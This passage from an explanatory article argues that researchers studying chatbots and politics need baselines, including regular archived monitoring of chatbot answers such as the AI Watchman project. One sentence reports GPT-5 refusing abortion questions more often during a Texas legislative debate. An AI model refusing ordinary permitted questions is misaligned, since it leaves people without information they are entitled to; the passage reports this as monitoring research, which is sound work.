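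Television researchers mostly lacked such a starting point, because the long-running survey questions they rely on date from 1952 or later, when television was already spreading. Researchers still have time to do better with AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited by States United. But people who have never used one are becoming fewer and probably less typical, so they make a worse comparison group each year.

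Researchers also need a baseline for the chatbots. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that if no one asks a chatbot a question at the time, researchers can't find out later how it would have answered. They argue for asking the main systems the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. It recorded that GPT-5 refused to answer questions about abortion more often while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and that refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't say whether the debate caused the change.

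Some of this record already exists. Cen and colleagues have published chatbots' answers from the 2024 campaign, and Vasilyev has published answers from the weeks before the 2026 midterms. Anyone can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and question it years later. That doesn't work for the consumer apps that most voters use, because their answers also depend on hidden instructions and on what the web contained that day.
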